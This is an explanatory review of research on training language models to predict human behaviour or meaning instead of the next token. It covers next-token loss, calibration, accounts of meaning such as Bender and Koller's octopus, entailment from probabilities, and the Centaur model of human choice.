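# Training language models to predict people or meaning instead of the next token

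## Next-token loss and the two kinds of alternative

Given the opening of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of their command of language from one exercise, repeated over trillions of words of mostly human writing. The model predicts the next fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the fragment the writer used and adjusts the model slightly. Some researchers want to replace this exercise or add to it. One kind of alternative trains a model to predict what people choose, how they rate a sentence, how long their eyes rest on a word, or how their brains respond to it. The other kind trains a model on a target meant to represent the meaning of a text, regardless of its exact wording.

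### From text to probabilities

Engineers call the fragments tokens. A common way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give an example in *Large Language Models*. In the string abcababc, the most frequent pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On web text, this turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Because the merges depend only on frequency, nothing in the vocabulary connects "safety" with "protection".

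The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. A neural network transforms these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The numbers it produces for an input at a given layer are a representation of that input. The final layer converts the last representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. Researchers also use "embedding" for a vector that represents a whole sentence or passage, so that the distance between two vectors can serve as a measure of difference in meaning. Synonyms often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, but training does not guarantee this, as Baptista and colleagues point out.

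### The loss and what minimises it

Write $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for the tokens of a training text, $\theta$ for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it outputs. The next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(x_\ell \mid x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}).$$

Each term is the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and the token that occurred, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Statisticians call this negative log-likelihood, and psycholinguists, who apply it to single words, call it surprisal. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the loss is 0 for a token given a probability of 100%, 0.69 for one given 50%, and 4.6 for one given 1%.

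Such numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level, which is the score of a model that gives every option equal probability. Chance is log 10,000, or 9.2 per token, for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and log 2, or 0.69, when a person picks one of two buttons. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) measured a perplexity of 17.85 on unseen web text for a small model from Meta's Llama family after some further next-token training. That corresponds to a loss of about 2.9 per token, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about 18 tokens.

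Now suppose that many writers reach the same point in a text, and that a share $p(v)$ of them continue with token $v$. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log \pi_\theta(v) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the writers' own choices, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the writers' shares exactly. Baptista and colleagues derive the same result for whole sequences, provided the model is flexible enough to express the true distribution.

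In an example from Zheng and Shani, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each after the words "practice the following sun". The training text has "safety", so the loss pushes the raw score for "safety" up in proportion to 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 and the score for "protection" down in proportion to 0.32. If 32% of writers use "protection" there, though, the loss pushes its score up by 0.68 in 32% of cases and down by 0.32 in the other 68%. These pushes cancel exactly, so the score stays the same on average. With enough data, the model therefore gives a synonym a probability equal to the share of writers who use it.

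### Base models, fine-tuning and post-training

Developers call the long first stage of next-token training pretraining, and the model it produces a base model. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would.

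Fine-tuning resumes training from the base model's parameters on a much smaller and more specific collection of text, usually with the same loss. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They typically include instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers of its own and training strengthens those that score well. In the version that uses human feedback, the score $r$ comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, and the objective becomes

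$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. The minimiser is now the earlier model's distribution, reweighted towards high-scoring answers, rather than the distribution of human continuations.

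### Why critics object

Critics of next-token training look at single examples rather than the limit. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) complain that the loss counts "mom" as an error where the text has "mother". In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) note that "attached" or "put" would work as well as "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here", yet the loss treats the options as mutually exclusive. For a single example, this criticism is plainly right, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. Two models that give that token the same probability get the same loss, even if one gives the remaining probability to a synonym and the other gives it to "giraffe".

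The cancellation described above repairs this only if the same context recurs many times, but most passages longer than a few words occur only once in any collection of text. A model therefore has to carry over what it learned from similar contexts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that real models do this well enough. The researchers, at Apple, gave trivia and mathematics questions to models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters and drew 50 answers per question. They then grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

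Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence, without having been trained for it. Small models did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the next-token loss. If a model were 70% confident in cases where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer would reduce the loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement. The explanation requires the model to have some estimate of its answer before it writes the first token. Consistent with this, calibration failed on mathematics problems when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers have proved parts of the argument and conjecture the rest.

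Post-training often destroyed this calibration. In one model family, a version trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, was badly miscalibrated. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning did better. Faults that users notice in an assistant therefore need not come from the next-token loss. Still, calibration is a modest achievement, because a model's confidence about a meaning can match its accuracy even when its accuracy is low. The result also leaves open whether another loss would achieve the same calibration with less data.

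A stronger form of the complaint, that a model must deal only in surface tokens because training scores only those, rests on a bad inference. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares it with the claim that people doing arithmetic are really thinking about reproduction because natural selection shaped their brains. The essay's strongest example is a study from the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude anticipates the end of a line of text. The researchers found that the model tracks its position along the line on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, which nobody could have inferred from the loss. For the same reason, optimists cannot tell what a model represents from a low loss alone.

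Another objection concerns the text that comes before each prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, distinguish two procedures that both go by that name. In training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from what the writer wrote, even if it guessed earlier tokens wrongly. In use, the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, makes a model build on its own errors as if they were true and drift into falsehood.

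*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarises a subtler failure, described by Bachmann and Nagarajan, that arises during training. Suppose the correct answer is a route through a network of roads, and only the first turn is a real choice. At every later position, the model is given the correct route so far and only has to continue along the one road that leads onward. It learns these easy steps but gets little signal about the first turn, which requires planning.

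It is unclear how much exposure bias matters for text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when an audio model had to continue from its own output, but cites experiments in which the effect on text models was small. Exposure bias is also separate from the synonym problem. A loss that accepted "protection" for "safety" would not reduce exposure bias if the model still trained on real prefixes. Reinforcement learning largely avoids exposure bias because the model learns from text it has generated itself.

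### Next-token training already predicts people

The shares $p(v)$ in the derivation above describe what writers do. Human text is human behaviour, so a model that minimises the next-token loss on it is predicting people, one token at a time. Predicting the text of an argument or an apology well means predicting how somebody argued or apologised. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) criticise this setup because a base model's only objective is to predict a text "authored by some other agent". Children also learn from whether a listener understood them. The researchers tried to supply that missing signal by rewarding a small model when a second model could answer questions from its summaries. The training changed how the small model wrote but did not improve its grammar.

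So predicting tokens and predicting people differ in degree. Next-token training doesn't control which people the model learns to predict. The writers are whoever published on the web, and developers then filter their text. Baptista and colleagues note that this filtering shifts the distribution the model learns. Next-token training also leaves out what people do without writing it down, such as pausing over an ambiguous word. A human-predictive objective rewards a model during training for predicting measured human responses of this kind, including choices, ratings, reading times and brain activity.

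### Three ways to depart from it

The smallest departure from standard next-token training keeps the loss formula and changes which data or tokens the loss counts. In selective language modelling, which Zheng and Shani list as related to their method, a reference model marks the useful tokens and the loss ignores the others. Selecting tokens can also train a model to predict people. If the training text is a transcript of a psychology experiment and the loss counts only the tokens that record the participant's choices, the loss measures how well the model predicts that participant. The best-known example is Centaur, a model of human choice.

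Another departure adds a term tied to human measurements:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{human}}(\theta).$$

For example, $L_{\mathrm{human}}$ can be the squared difference between the time readers spent on each word and the time a formula predicts from the model's surprisal. The weight $\lambda$ then determines how much accuracy in predicting text the model gives up to fit readers better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward also derives from human data, but only the reward model learns to predict people, while the language model learns to produce what people are likely to approve of.

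The third departure changes what counts as a correct answer. Suppose both "safety" and "protection" are acceptable in the sun example, and the loss is computed from their combined probability. The model's 32% and 32% add up to 64%, and the loss on the example falls from 1.14 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues use this loss, which sums the probabilities in a concept set, a group of words that express the same meaning in a given context. They mix it with the next-token loss, in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The mixture matters because the concept-set loss depends only on the set's total probability, so 63% on "safety" and 1% on "protection" would give the same loss. A more radical version, latent prediction, drops the list of words and trains the model to predict an embedding of the missing or coming text. Both are meaning-based objectives, which reward matching the sense of a text rather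 than its exact tokens.

### The four-step argument

Human-predictive and meaning-based objectives come from different research traditions, but one argument connects them. People respond to what words mean, so a model that predicts their responses well must have captured meaning. If it has, its internal representations could supply the target that next-token training lacks. The argument has four steps, as follows.

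1. Some models predict people accurately. For this to be true, a model must predict people and tasks that it did not meet in training. It must beat chance and simple statistical rivals by a clear margin, and come reasonably close to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people's responses vary unpredictably.

2. They could do so only by representing meaning. Here "meaning" needs a definition that a test could contradict. It must also be the case that no cheaper source of information, such as word frequency, sentence length or the habits of experimental participants, yields the same accuracy.

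3. Those representations can be turned into a training target. Someone must be able to compute the target automatically for new text, in quantities that suit training. It has to score two wordings of one thought as close and two different thoughts as far apart, and it has to keep doing so once another model is under pressure to score well on it.

4. Training on that target handles meaning better than next-token training does. The comparison must give both methods the same data and computation, and the advantage must appear on tests that the target did not itself define. It must also disappear when the experimenters scramble the target's content, for instance by replacing each set of synonyms with random words; otherwise the gain could come from the extra training signal alone.

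## What "meaning" could be for a training objective

Training a model on meaning requires first deciding what to measure. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several accounts of meaning, and each leads to a different loss and requires different human data. The sentences "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words, illustrate how four of these accounts differ.

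### Four accounts and one pair of sentences

Many semanticists identify the meaning of a sentence with the conditions under which it is true, and the meaning of a name or noun with what it refers to. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) treats a sentence's meaning as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Suppose a dog and a man can each bite the other, which gives four situations: neither bites, only the dog bites, only the man bites, or both bite. "The dog bit the man" then means the set {only the dog, both}, and "The man bit the dog" means {only the man, both}. A loss based on this account would present the model with a situation and a sentence, and penalise it for assigning a low probability to the correct verdict, true or false. People could supply the verdicts by judging sentences against photographs,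 videos or written descriptions. A model that ignores word order would judge both sentences the same way, so it would get one of them wrong whenever only the dog or only the man bites.

Another account locates meaning in inference, that is, in what follows from a sentence and what it follows from. "The dog bit the man" entails "something bit the man", but "the man bit the dog" does not. A model could be trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the loss would be the cross-entropy on the label. Crowd workers have already labelled large collections of such pairs. However, their labels can depend on what they assume about the sentences. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" can both be true, and neither entails the other, but an annotator who assumes that they describe a single bite will label them as a contradiction.

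Meaning could also be what a speaker wants to get across. A neighbour who says "the dog bit the man" may want to warn you about the dog, while a teacher may say it to illustrate English word order. Either sentence could also be used to report that a party got out of hand, so whether the two count as close would depend on the occasion. A loss for intentions would therefore need the occasion as well as the sentence, and it would score the model's guess at the speaker's purpose. Speakers could report their purposes, or researchers could record how listeners react, although listeners sometimes misunderstand.

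Finally, meaning could be the pattern of similarities that people perceive. The loss would then penalise mismatches between people's similarity ratings and the distances among the model's embeddings. People would rate the two sentences as similar if asked about topic, but as very different if asked about the event. Even a good rating is only one number, so it can show that the sentences differ but not who bit whom. An embedding that averages word vectors puts the two sentences at distance zero, so it could match ratings of topic fairly well and still be useless for deciding which sentence is true.

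*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics of language models wrongly treat "meaning" and "understanding" as single things. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake, for example by taking success on a similarity loss as evidence that a model has truth conditions. Proponents of the four-step argument need to say which account of meaning they have in mind in its second step.

### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. It defines meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intents. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) writes this as $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ is the set of possible expressions and $I$ the set of possible intents.

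1. To know a language's meanings is to know which intents go with which forms, and intents concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. Forms alone do not reveal which intents they go with.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to support the claim that forms do not reveal intents. Two people on land send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. Its replies may pass for a human's for a while. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains that, according to the argument, harder queries will expose the octopus. If it has to pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, knowing which words accompany "coconut"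 does not help, because it has never seen what any of these words stand for.

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They argued that it could not learn what the programs do. They conceded one possible exception, which Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) describe in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. Unit tests state what output a piece of code should give, and might act as a weak link to execution.

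Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to training on text, so it would not apply to training on truth judgements about photographs. Reading times and sentence ratings are not text either, but they don't show the model what the words refer to.

### Meaning as relations among internal states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the starting definition. They object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing it. "Perpetual motion machine" has meaning, though no such machine exists. The examples people have seen don't fix the meaning of "postage stamp" either. We could understand a stamp made of clear glass, or one that exists only online, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call the view that meaning comes from such relations conceptual role theory.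 Similarly, in physics, $f = m \cdot a$ relates its three terms without defining any of them, and most people who use it could say little about what mass ultimately is.

If this is right, researchers can't tell from the training data or the loss whether a model has meanings. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained on text place colour words in roughly the same arrangement as the colours themselves. To explain how this could happen, they compare text to a projection of thought. In some physical systems, a series of measurements of one variable is enough to reconstruct the shape of a process with many variables. Similarly, people's concepts shaped the text, so the text may contain enough information to reconstruct how those concepts relate.

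Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that the octopus knows everything. It lacks the part of a coconut's conceptual role that concerns its appearance, and they treat reference as one optional part of a role. Others think this concedes too little. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even an account based on inference needs some interaction with the world to link words to perception and action. Another worry is that one web of relations can fit the world in more than one way, as an unlabeled map may fit two coastlines. Piantadosi and Hill find a partial answer in experiments where a few examples of grounding were enough to align a text model's structure with the real one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and infers an "implicit grounding" from similarities between text embeddings and embeddings of images, sounds and neural signals.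 But matching structure is evidence about patterns of similarity, and it takes a further argument to show that words in the model refer to things.

The conceptual role view is attractive for a training objective because a program can compute relations among states. It is also a demanding test, since a model's states for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" must differ so that only the first makes it likely that the man needs a bandage.

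### Whether a model's words refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Mandelkern and the linguist Linzen dispute the claim that the training data are mere forms, but not the importance of reference. They begin with ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", though the trails aren't about anyone. Luke, a logic student, reads the same words in a short article and sends them in a text message. He says something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is that he proved it, which is true of Gödel instead. His word still refers to Peano because of its history, a chain of uses running back through other speakers to the man himself.

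This is externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made prominent. In Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if neither population knows any chemistry. The words a language model trains on have histories too. If the model counts as a member of the linguistic community, its word "Peano" may refer to Peano without any experience on its part. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it is a member. They regard Mollo and Millière, who wrote on the grounding of language models in the same year, as close allies, since both papers present externalism as a possible way to defend the claim that models' words refer.

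One objection is that language models lack the intentions needed to refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, for Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good reply to a more demanding version of the objection, on which the speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. Luke refers to Peano even though his beliefs fit Gödel. Kripke's requirement is much less demanding, but whether a model meets even that is still disputed.

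Externalism is little help in designing a loss. If the history of a word's use fixes its reference, a model that confuses dogs with men still refers to dogs when it uses "dog", just as a good model does, and no amount of training improves the connection. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that Bender and Koller asked instead whether a model can learn how forms relate to meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

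### When statements of equality are enough

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formally study Bender and Koller's exception for unit tests. Their learner can test whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as a programmer does by writing `assert x == 3`, but it never has to identify the values themselves. After a finite number of these tests, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot run any tests, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

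The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, then represents each expression by the position of the first string in the list with the same value. Two expressions get the same position exactly when their values are equal.

The method breaks down when values depend on context. Consider programs containing a function that returns whether a visible number $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. The learner must determine whether this function always returns True. Suppose it has asked about several values of $n$, the largest of them 1,000, and the answer was yes every time. Both an infinite $M$ and $M = 1{,}001$ would produce those answers, and the function's outputs would differ only for larger $n$, so no finite set of questions can show that the function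 always returns True.

The proof uses a strict standard, since the learner must be perfect over unlimited contexts. If $n$ had an upper limit, the learner could find $M$ by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but they say they have proved nothing about it.

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary language-model training succeeds even on strongly transparent languages. They trained a model with GPT-2's design and about 87 million parameters to predict the next token in strings such as "(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)", where T and F stand for true and false. They then applied a simple classifier to the model's frozen representations to predict whether two new formulas had the same truth value. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 50% for an untrained model. When the researchers changed the language so that the surrounding text could invert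 the value of T, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

The training data had to show how "=" behaves. Without examples of the form a = a, the classifier did no better than chance, even when the data included each equation in reverse. In English, the researchers looked at phrases such as "believes that", where replacing one name for a person with another can make a true sentence false. They found little sign that the largest GPT-2 and BERT models represented this. Both models are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

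### Reading entailment off probabilities

Text also carries information about meaning because writers choose what to say based on what they believe. Merrill and colleagues turn this into a theorem about entailment, where $x$ entails $y$ if $y$ is true in every situation in which $x$ is true. In their simplest model, a speaker chooses uniformly at random among all the sentences that are true in the situation. If $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$.

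The bites show why. Let there be three sentences: "the dog bit the man" ($d$), "the man bit the dog" ($m$) and "something bit the man" ($s$). Take three equally likely situations. In one, only the dog bites, so $d$ and $s$ are true. In another, dog and man bite each other, and all three are true. In the last, a cat bites the man, and only $s$ is true. Leaving aside the option of stopping,

$$p(ds) = p(dd) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 0.12, \qquad p(dm) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.04.$$

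Wherever the speaker can say $d$, she can equally well say $s$, so the probabilities match. She can follow $d$ with $m$ only in the situation where both bite.

Real people don't recite random truths. The more realistic speakers in the paper follow principles from the philosopher Paul Grice and weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. They have no reason to state what they have already implied. For them, the test uses the score

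$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\mathrm{end})} - \log \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\mathrm{end})},$$

where "end" marks the end of the text. A score of zero means that saying $y$ after $x$ is as redundant as saying $y$ twice, so $x$ entails $y$. An erratum adds that pairs that nearly contradict each other can also score close to zero.

The theorem requires exact probabilities. Estimating them by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences if each had four words, roughly the training data of GPT-3, and about $10^{17}$ if each had ten. A neural network can generalise beyond counts, but the next-token loss barely penalises poor estimates of $p(yy)$, because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row. Still, the theorem weakens the case for new objectives, because under its assumptions the distribution that next-token training approximates already contains the entailments. A meaning-based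 objective could only make them easier to learn.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using pairs that crowd workers had labelled. The score separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, and more accurately in models that predicted text better. The theory says that entailed sentences should score lower, but they scored higher on all the broad collections. Only some constructions, notably sentences with "and" and "or", followed the original prediction.

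To find out why, the researchers searched ordinary text for sentences that the previous five entailed. These made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, whereas a strict Gricean speaker should produce about one in 100,000 at most. People repeat themselves for emphasis, like the restaurant reviewer who complains of a lemon in his beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." They also sum up and draw conclusions. A model of speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something did not explain the reversed sign, but one in which an explanation makes the conclusion easier to process might.

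I would put less weight on the success of the reversed test than on the failure of the predicted one.

Word repetition could be a simpler explanation, because an entailed sentence usually repeats words from the sentence before it, and language models tend to copy. A baseline that used only sentence length did worse than the test, but length does not capture repetition. A comparison that controls for repetition would follow "the dog bit the man" with either "something bit the man" or "something bit the dog". Both repeat three words from the original sentence, but only the first is entailed by it.

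### Logical constraints on token probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, check whether a model's predictions fit together logically. They treat "this token is an acceptable continuation here" as a statement with a probability, which they derive from the token's probability and the number of plausible alternatives. They then connect these statements with rules, such as "if 'dog' is acceptable after 'A Golden Retriever is a', then 'mammal' is too". The score for a rule $F$ is the probability $P(F)$ that it holds, assuming the statements are independent. A model passes an example if $P(F)$ is higher than it would be if every statement had a probability of 50%.

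The researchers tested twelve base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. One rule was that a token should be acceptable in exactly one of a sentence and its negation. The models passed on 16% to 23% of examples. On the rule about dogs and mammals, larger models did worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest.

These numbers need careful interpretation because a next-token probability reflects what writers say as well as what is true. Writers may well call a Golden Retriever a dog far more often than a mammal. A model that gives "dog" 90% and "mammal" 30% satisfies the rule with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%, below the chance level of 75%. A model that gives both 10% reaches 91% and passes, even though it assigns little probability to either word. Richardson and colleagues rescale the probabilities to reduce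 these effects, and they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Their scores can also serve as a loss, $-\log P(F)$. If $F$ states that every token in a text is acceptable where it occurs, and the raw token probabilities are used, this is exactly the next-token loss. Such a rule leaves only one permissible combination of truth values, so for $n$ tokens it carries $n$ bits of information. The negation rule carries one bit and the dog and mammal rule about 0.4. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why next-token training works so well, since the information content $I(F)$ appears in the gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts the model:

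$$\nabla(-\log P(F)) = -\frac{P_0(F)}{P(F)}\, 2^{I(F)}\, \nabla P(F).$$

Here $P_0(F)$ is the chance level. But $2^{I(F)}$ is by definition $1/P_0(F)$, so the two factors cancel and leave the ordinary derivative of a logarithm. The bit count is a better reason to doubt that logical rules could replace next-token training, because each rule excludes so little. The rules might still work as a supplement, but Richardson and colleagues did not train any models on them.

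## Models trained to predict people's choices

The four-step argument begins with models that predict people accurately, including people and tasks that were not in their training data. Psychologists have usually built models for one kind of task at a time. Prospect theory, for example, predicts choices between gambles but not how people learn or plan. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) tried to cover many tasks with a single model. They fine-tuned a language model on written records of psychology experiments to predict each participant's next choice.

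### Building Centaur

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. In some experiments, called bandit tasks, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. In others they pick between gambles, sort shapes into categories, memorise items or plan several moves ahead. The original data files have little in common, so the researchers transcribed each participant's whole session into English, with the instructions first and then each trial in order.

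One of the experiments asks participants to learn which trees grow well in two gardens. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the participant gets a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 for the North garden, rejects it by pressing J, and earns nothing. The text adds that accepting the tree would have earned 50 points, then presents the next tree.

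Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters alone and trained a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. If $W$ is one of the model's large matrices of numbers, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Training changes $B$ and $A$ but not $W$. Centaur uses $r = 8$. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers beside 67 million frozen ones. Over the whole model, the additions come to 0.15% of the original parameters, and one pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

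The loss is the next-token loss, computed only on the tokens that record a participant's responses. If the participant presses J for the twelfth tree and the model gave J a probability of 80%, that choice adds 0.22 to the loss. The instructions, the trees and the points are in the context but don't count toward the loss. The context also includes the participant's real choices on the first eleven trees, whatever the model predicted for them.

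### New participants and new tasks

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and held out the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. They then tried experiments not in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Task-specific cognitive model |
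|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave the participants' actual choices a probability of 64% on average (the geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, though the comparison somewhat favored it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately and test it on that person's remaining trials. Here both Centaur and the cognitive models had to predict people they had not been fitted to, but Centaur could pick up each person's habits from the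 earlier part of the transcript.

The new tasks differ in how far they depart from those in Psych-101. In the planning task, participants choose a vehicle that usually, but not always, takes them to a particular place, and then look for a reward there. Psych-101 has a version with spaceships and planets, and the test used magic carpets instead. The three-option bandit also departs only modestly, since Psych-101 contains bandits with two options and with more than three. The cognitive model for this bandit did little better than chance (log 3, or 1.10), so the comparison with Llama is more informative.

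Logical reasoning was further from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately left out such experiments. Fine-tuning improved predictions there too, but they may still be poor. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five options per question. If every response was a choice among five, random guessing would give a negative log-likelihood of log 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. Centaur also predicted choices better in six further experiments, including moral decisions and economic games, while smaller and untuned models did well only on some of them.

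Centaur's probabilities also help predict how long people take to respond, which it was never trained on. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are more uncertain among the options. Binz and colleagues used each model's uncertainty to predict nearly four million response times. The regression explained 58% of the variance with Centaur, 40% with Llama and 38% with the cognitive models.

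### Assistants predict people worse than base models do

Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. It adds studies of language, perception and economic games, and includes more children and non-Western participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the dataset through a public call to researchers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz and colleagues used it to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with the assistants that developers had made from them.

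The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. Binz and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average losses divided by the typical spread of the losses. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. By convention, a value around 0.2 is small, so these effects are slight but consistent. The assistants did even worse when the researchers wrapped the transcripts in the developers' intended chat format, so the gap is not an artefact of using raw transcripts.

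The gap has widened over time in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, it was d = 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. The evidence for this trend comes from only one developer, and the small gap in Qwen2 suggests that post-training need not do much damage.

Post-training may worsen predictions partly by making models overconfident. People are erratic, and a model that gives one option a 99% probability scores very badly whenever somebody picks another. But the assistants named the participant's choice correctly less often than their base models, which overconfidence alone would not cause, so post-training must also change which option a model considers most likely. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for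 correct answers overwrites the human biases that the base model had learned, which fits the pattern, but they did not test this directly.

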